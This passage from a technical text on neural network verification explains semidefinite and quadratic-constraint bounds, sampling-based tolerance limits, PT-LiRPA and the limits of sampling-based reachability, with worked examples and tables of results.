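Activation functions can be fitted in the same way, with quadratic bounds instead of lines. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) introduced a method that replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that its input a and output h always satisfy. For a ReLU, the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(a − h) = 0 describe the function exactly. An input x between l and u satisfies (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0.

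To bound c·y, their method, DeepSDP, looks for an offset d and a multiplier for each condition such that

d − c·y = (weighted sum of the conditions) + (sum of squares).

The multipliers on inequalities must be nonnegative. Every term on the right is then at least 0 for any actual run of the network, so c·y ≤ d. Finding the smallest d that can be proved this way is a semidefinite program, and each face of a template polytope needs its own program. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) describes this program as the dual of a quadratic optimisation problem.

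In the small network, with a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, multiplying out confirms that

1 + √2 − (h₁ + h₂) = (½ + √2/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²) + (√2/2)[h₁(a₁ − h₁) + h₂(a₂ − h₂)] + (√2/4)(h₁ + h₂ − x₁ − √2)² + (√2/4)(h₁ − h₂ − x₂)² + ½(x₁ − 1)².

On the right, the first two terms are nonnegative for inputs in [−1, 1], the bracket is zero for ReLUs, and the rest are squares. So h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + √2, and y₁ ≤ 1.5 + √2 ≈ 2.91. This is the best bound DeepSDP can give here. The true maximum is 2.5, and a linear program with a separate triangle relaxation for each neuron gives 3.5. DeepSDP's bound is tighter than the linear program's because its squares combine both neurons with the inputs.

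DeepSDP can also use inequalities that compare pairs of neurons. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so (hᵢ − hⱼ)(aᵢ − aⱼ) ≥ (hᵢ − hⱼ)² for any two neurons. This inequality is valid, unlike the pairwise one in LipSDP, which compares how two neurons change between different inputs. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests, pairs within a layer didn't help, but pairs across layers tightened the bounds considerably. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

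They compared upper bounds on random networks with ten inputs and one output, averaging over 100 networks of each depth:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum (MILP) | DeepSDP | Linear program | Time, MILP | Time, DeepSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.04 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 26 s | 8 s |
| 5 | no result | 219 | 3,005 | – | 165 s |

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a network that controls a linear system. The user chooses the face directions of a polytope that will contain the next set of states, and a semidefinite program finds the smallest offset it can prove for each face. That polytope becomes the starting set for the following step. Two extra ReLU layers represent limits on the control signal, such as the maximum force of a motor.

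Hu and colleagues used the eight directions of an octagon for the double integrator. They proved that from every starting position between 2.5 and 3, with a speed of at most 0.25 in either direction, the system gets within 0.25 of the origin in six steps without breaking the limits on position and speed. They switched to ellipsoids for a quadrotor with six state variables, because suitable faces are hard to find in higher dimensions. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear one to handle larger problems.

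### Fitting quadratics to tanh

No finite set of quadratic inequalities describes tanh exactly. The generic inequalities, h(a − h) ≥ 0 and h² ≤ 1, also admit a large region around the curve. Khalife and colleagues fit tighter inequalities of the form q(a, h) ≥ 0. They want q to be positive at samples on the curve and negative at chosen points off it, so that the inequality excludes the off-curve points. The fit is a convex quadratic program that allows violations at a penalty, so a candidate inequality can fail even at some of the samples used to fit it.

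The proof stage looks for a sum-of-squares certificate. The identity θ² − θ/2 + 0.0625 = (θ − 0.25)² is a simple example, and it holds for every real θ. Proving θ² ≤ θ requires the condition that θ lies in [0, 1], because the inequality is false elsewhere. The condition θ(1 − θ) ≥ 0 is enough, since θ − θ² = 1 · θ(1 − θ). In general, if a set satisfies gⱼ ≥ 0 for some polynomials gⱼ, the prover looks for sums of squares σⱼ such that

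q − σ₁g₁ − … − σₘgₘ

is also a sum of squares. Then q ≥ 0 on the whole set. A semidefinite program can carry out this search, and Khalife and colleagues keep only the candidates for which it succeeds.

Sum-of-squares proofs need polynomials, and tanh is not one, so Khalife and colleagues enclose it in a narrow band. They divide the range from −20 to 20 into ten intervals and approximate tanh by degree-seven polynomials on the eight inner intervals and by constants on the two outer ones, each with a proven error limit. If a fitted inequality q ≥ 0 holds throughout the band, it also holds on tanh. They proved eight fitted inequalities this way, and these, together with h² ≤ 1, replace each tanh neuron in the semidefinite program.

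Khalife and colleagues compared the resulting output ranges with those of other tools on random tanh networks, using 100 networks of each size. Positive percentages mean that the other method's range was wider:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Generic quadratics | CORA | α-CROWN | Time, fitted quadratics | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 16 neurons | +72% | +16% | −2% | 0.6 s | 3.4 s |
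| 10 | 6 of 16 neurons | +95% | +11% | −25% | 3.7 s | 23 s |
| 40 | 2 of 64 neurons | +73% | +23% | +19% | 18 s | 3.3 s |
| 40 | 6 of 64 neurons | +84% | +29% | +25% | 378 s | 22 s |

The comparison with generic quadratics is the clearest evidence that the fitting stage helps, because the two versions differ only in how they describe tanh. The fitted version takes longer because it has nine multipliers per neuron instead of two. The generic version needed only 18 seconds on the largest networks. The times for α-CROWN come from a different machine with a GPU.

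The advantage was much smaller on a trained network, an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Khalife and colleagues enclosed its four outputs in two planes, with 180 face directions in each. Their offsets were 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's on average, but took 28.5 seconds to compute, compared with 3.6 for α-CROWN. They confirmed these bounds with α,β-CROWN and checked the fitted inequalities with separate logic solvers, but left a full treatment of rounding errors to future work.

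ReLU networks don't need the fitting stage, because quadratic constraints already describe ReLU exactly. On ACAS Xu, Khalife and colleagues tightened the semidefinite program by linking neurons in blocks of up to ten and narrowing the neuron ranges layer by layer. For the first output, the average width of the range was 93, compared with 373 for α-CROWN.

Each of these bounds took about 258 seconds to compute, not counting the work on neuron ranges, and a box around five outputs needs ten of them. α-CROWN took 3.1 seconds for the whole network, so it could bound roughly 800 pieces of the input set in the time the semidefinite programs take to produce one box. Combining the two methods by giving α-CROWN the tighter neuron ranges narrowed its output ranges by about a third.

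## Bounds estimated from samples alone: tolerance limits and sample counts

When the proof stage takes too long, or the user can run a network but can't see its weights, people often draw random inputs and use the largest value they see as a face's offset. This offset is usually too low, so the face isn't sound, but statistics can still bound the fraction of inputs whose outputs fall outside it.

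### What 459 random inputs guarantee

The basic result goes back to Samuel Wilks in 1942. Draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the input set, and let M be the largest value of c·f(x) among them. Let t be the value that c·f(x) exceeds on exactly 1% of the input set. If c·f(x) exceeds M on more than 1% of the set, then M is below t, so no sample fell in the top 1%. The probability of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at n = 459. So 459 random inputs give 99% confidence that c·f(x) exceeds the largest sampled value on at most 1% of the input set. This count is the same for every network, whatever its input dimension.

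In the small network, y₁ is within δ of its maximum of 2.5 on about δ/4 of the input square. The top 1% of inputs therefore give values within about 0.04 of the maximum, and the sampled maximum is at least 2.46 with 99% confidence. The output y₂ approaches its maximum of 2 only near the corner (1, 1). It is within δ of that maximum on a fraction 3δ²/32 of the square, so the top 1% of inputs include values as much as 0.33 below it, and the sampled maximum might be only 1.67.

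Bounding a value from both sides takes more samples. With 662 sampled inputs, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of inputs give a value outside the range between the smallest and largest values seen. With 459, the confidence is only 94%.

### Why an adversary can beat the guarantee

Wilks's result limits the fraction of inputs whose output exceeds the sampled maximum, but not how far those outputs exceed it. Suppose the small network had another output, ReLU(100(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)), which is zero except on 0.125% of the square and reaches 10 at the corner (1, 1). In 56% of runs, all 459 samples would miss that region and the sampled maximum would be 0. Wilks's guarantee would still be correct in those runs, since far fewer than 1% of inputs give an output above 0, but an adversary who can read the weights would choose the corner.

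The problem is much worse for images. If a neuron adds up the changes to 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to ε, an adversary can reach 784ε by raising every pixel by ε. Random changes mostly cancel, so the largest of 350,000 random sums would be about 75ε, roughly a tenth of the true maximum. A network can therefore withstand almost all random noise and still be easy to attack.

### Sampled ranges inside a linear relaxation

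Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use samples inside the network instead of only at its output. Linear relaxation needs a range for every hidden neuron, and proved ranges tend to get looser with depth. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces them with sampled ones:

1. Draw random inputs, run the network on them, and record the value entering each hidden neuron.
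2. Take the smallest and largest values as the neuron's range.
3. Widen the range by an estimate of how far the true extremes lie beyond the samples.
4. Run an ordinary linear relaxation, such as CROWN, with these ranges.

The slack in the relaxation sometimes makes up for a range that is slightly too narrow. In the small network, both hidden neurons have inputs in [−2, 2]. A sampled range of [−1.72, 1.72] would leave out just under 1% of inputs at each end. The upper line would then be 0.5a + 0.86, and the bound on y₁ would fall from 3.5 to 3.22, which is tighter and still correct. But the bound on y₂ would be 1.86, which is wrong because the input (1, 1) gives y₂ = 2.

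Marzari and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons, whose true minimum output is −33. CROWN gives a lower bound of −42 with ranges from interval arithmetic. It gives −34.4 with ranges from 10,000 samples and −34.9 when those ranges are widened. Both sampled bounds are correct here, although two of the unwidened ranges in the second layer are slightly too narrow.

### Estimating how far the samples fall short

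The widening step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Sort the sampled values as Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … and let m be the true minimum. Suppose that the fraction of inputs within δ of the minimum shrinks in proportion to δᵃ when δ is small. With many samples, ((Y₁ − m)/(Y₂ − m))ᵃ is then about equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It follows that, with probability 1 − p, m lies no further below Y₁ than

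(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1).

A wide gap between the two smallest samples therefore gives a large correction. The method estimates a from the spacing of the other sorted values and treats the maximum in the same way.

Marzari and colleagues print the formula with the exponent −a instead of −1/a. The two agree when a = 1, as for the maximum of y₁ in the small network. For larger a, the printed correction is too small and holds with probability (1 − p)^(a²) instead of 1 − p. For the maximum of y₂, where a = 2, a nominal probability of 99% is actually 96%. If a neuron depends on five inputs and reaches its extreme at a corner of the input box, a is 5 and the probability is only 78%. If the software uses the printed formula, the confidence levels in the experiments are too high.

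Even the corrected formula relies on assumptions that are hard to check. The samples must be independent and uniform, and there must be enough to show how the values behave near the extreme. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has no formula for how many are enough. The theory also assumes a smooth function, so for ReLU networks they propose splitting the neurons into on and off cases and sampling within each.

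### How confidence combines over many neurons

A linear relaxation is reliable only if all its neuron ranges are. One version of PT-LiRPA skips the correction and relies on Wilks's result. To be 99% confident that all the ranges hold together on 99% of inputs, each of m neurons gets only a share of the allowed error. By Marzari and colleagues' formula, the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network need about 309,000 samples each. (The formula treats each range as one-sided, so the true count is somewhat higher.)

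The other version uses the extreme value correction and is meant to cover every input. Each end of a range fails with probability at most p, so the ranges for all m neurons hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 99% confidence with 1,024 neurons, p can be at most about 0.000005. The correction grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so the ranges must be very wide to reach that confidence for the whole network.

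This conflicts with one of the paper's experiments. On an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, PT-LiRPA gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN only while p was at least 0.005. At that p, 2mp is above 10, so 1 − 2mp is negative and guarantees nothing about the network as a whole. Yet the paper reports large improvements on the same network and states that 1 − 2mp was at least 0.99. The 99% may apply to each neuron separately.

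Branch and bound reduces the confidence further. PT-LiRPA draws new samples for every piece of the problem, and a wrong range in any piece can invalidate the result. With B pieces, the guarantee should be 1 − 2mpB, but the paper still uses 1 − 2mp.

### What PT-LiRPA certified

Marzari and colleagues measured the largest ε at which each method could certify an image, averaged over ten images per network. They compared PT-LiRPA with CROWN and two probabilistic methods, PROVEN and randomised smoothing. PROVEN combines linear relaxation with probability bounds for random perturbations. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input many times and certifies the resulting classifier rather than the original network.

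| Network | CROWN (proved) | PROVEN | Randomised smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's radius was up to 3.31 times PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times that of randomised smoothing, though randomised smoothing did better on the last network. PT-LiRPA's radius was 1.4 to 1.9 times that of newer methods with proved bounds, such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

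A larger certified radius is an improvement only if it is correct, since ranges that are too narrow also produce larger radii. The best evidence that the ranges were wide enough comes from one image on one MNIST network, where an exact solver could find the true output ranges. PT-LiRPA's ranges contained all ten of them and were narrower than α-CROWN's. For the first output, PT-LiRPA gave [−17.44, −15.38] and α-CROWN gave [−17.77, −15.20].

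Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on competition tasks from 2022 and 2023:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Undecided, α,β-CROWN | Undecided, with PT-LiRPA | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time, with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Lattice networks, two inputs | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven lighting | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
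| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA returned "safe" in all eight undecided cases. On the other tasks it returned the same number of safe and unsafe answers as α,β-CROWN, but this is a weak test of its reliability because the program runs an attack first and uses the sampled ranges only if the attack finds no counterexample. The danger is that it could return "safe" for an unsafe network when the attack fails. SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, would test this directly.

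### Fitting an output set to samples

Samples can also determine a whole enclosure at once. Scenario optimisation replaces the requirement that a set contain almost all outputs with the requirement that it contain N sampled outputs, then looks for the best such set. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, apply it to networks whose inputs vary at random. If p numbers describe the set and the optimisation problem is convex, it is enough to take

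N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of samples, the fitted set then contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − ε. The method doesn't require access to the weights, and the inputs can follow any distribution, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

For a template polytope, the p numbers are the offsets, and the smallest offsets that contain all the samples are the largest sampled values in each template direction. With ε and δ both 0.01, an octagon with eight faces needs about 2,500 samples, and the 200-face octagon in ten dimensions needs about 41,000. For a single face, the formula gives 1,122 samples, although Wilks's result shows that 459 are enough.

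Anderson and Sojoudi's first example is a ReLU network with five inputs, hidden layers of 35 and 30 neurons, and two outputs. They fitted an ellipse described by its centre and size, so p = 3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 291 samples. The fitted ellipse stayed more than 42 units inside the safety limit, so they concluded that a random input has at least a 90% probability of giving an output at least that far inside the limit.

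The ellipse's proportions were chosen from the same 291 samples used to fit it, although the theorem assumes that the family of shapes is fixed in advance. ReachLipBnB can safely use samples to choose its directions because a proof follows. Without such a proof, the shape should be chosen using one set of samples and fitted using another.

Anderson and Sojoudi's second example shows that the smallest fitted set isn't always the most useful. The outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the safety requirement is y₂ ≥ −0.5. The smallest disc around the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, so it reaches down to y₂ = −1 and can't show that the network is safe. A larger disc with centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25 just satisfies the requirement. They therefore let the optimiser trade size against the safety margin. A template with a face in the direction (0, −1) avoids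 the problem, because the exact offset of that face is 0.

A later version of the work, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2021), gives a lower bound on the probability that the outputs are safe.

### Missed probability and missed distance

All these counts limit the share of inputs that an enclosure misses, but a controller's safety may depend on how far the missed states lie outside it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples it takes to recover a set of reachable states to within a distance r, meaning that every true state lies within r of the estimated set and every estimated state lies within r of the true set.

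A small missed probability doesn't ensure this, because a thin spike or a rarely visited region can extend far from the rest of the set while containing almost none of the samples. The sampling distribution matters too. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues started from a disc of radius 1 and let the dynamics stretch it to 2.7 times its width. With a million uniform samples, the average error of one estimator was 0.007. When they drew the same number of starting points from a distribution that thins out towards the disc's edge, the error was 0.18.

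To rule out such cases, Liu and colleagues assume that the initial set has no thin spikes and that the sampling density is nowhere too low. The dynamics must also be Lipschitz with constant L, so they can stretch distances by at most a factor of e^(LT) in time T. Even then, any method that uses N independent samples fails on some system with probability above δ if

N < ½ (e^(LT) R / 2r)ⁿ ln(1/(2δ)),

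where n is the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set.

The proof compares two balls, each with a small hole in a different place. The holes have a radius of just over 2r, so no estimate can be within r of both sets. A sample distinguishes the two sets only if it lands where one of them has a hole, and a hole takes up only about (2r/R)ⁿ of the volume.

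Suppose r is a tenth of R, the dynamics don't stretch the set, and the required confidence is 99%. The lower bound is then about 31,000 samples in six dimensions and 2 × 10¹⁴ in 20. If the dynamics double all distances, the six-dimensional figure rises 64-fold, to about two million. Liu and colleagues also prove that a certain number of samples is sufficient, and this number grows with 1/r at the same rate as the lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the constants differ greatly, and in the six-dimensional example the sufficient number is about 10¹¹.

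The theorem concerns flows of dynamical systems without outside inputs, including systems with a fixed controller, and assumes independent samples. It doesn't directly limit template polytopes, because the two balls have the same convex hull. Every template polytope that contains one ball therefore contains the other, and the faces don't depend on where the hole is.

Estimating a face's offset from samples is easier than finding a hole, but it also becomes impractical in high dimensions. If the outputs fill a ball uniformly, the probability that a sample lies within 0.1 radii of a given face is 0.0005 in six dimensions and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ in 20. Getting at least one such sample with 99% confidence takes about 9,800 samples in six dimensions and 1.8 billion in 20.

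### Searching for extreme samples

Adversarial sampling is meant to find the extremes with fewer samples. It starts from random initial states, then adjusts them by gradient ascent so that their endpoints move away from the centre of the endpoints found so far. Liu and colleagues compared it with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms, using the convex hull of the endpoints as the estimated set. An arm with k joints has 2k state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

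| State variables | Error reduction at 3,000 samples | Samples to halve the error, uniform | Samples to halve the error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 12 times as many | 7 times as many |
| 6 | 36% | 27 times as many | 13 times as many |
| 8 | 31% | 65 times as many | 23 times as many |

The last two columns follow from the slopes that Liu and colleagues fitted to their error curves. They conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling, but their slopes suggest that it also improves the rate over the range they tested, although each extra joint still makes the error harder to reduce. The lower bound doesn't determine how much the rate can improve, because adversarial samples depend on one another.

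The search can also increase the error when there are very few samples. With three, the error rose by 5% on the three-joint arm and 3% on the four-joint arm. Liu and colleagues explain that so few samples may cluster in a few extreme directions and leave the rest of the set uncovered.
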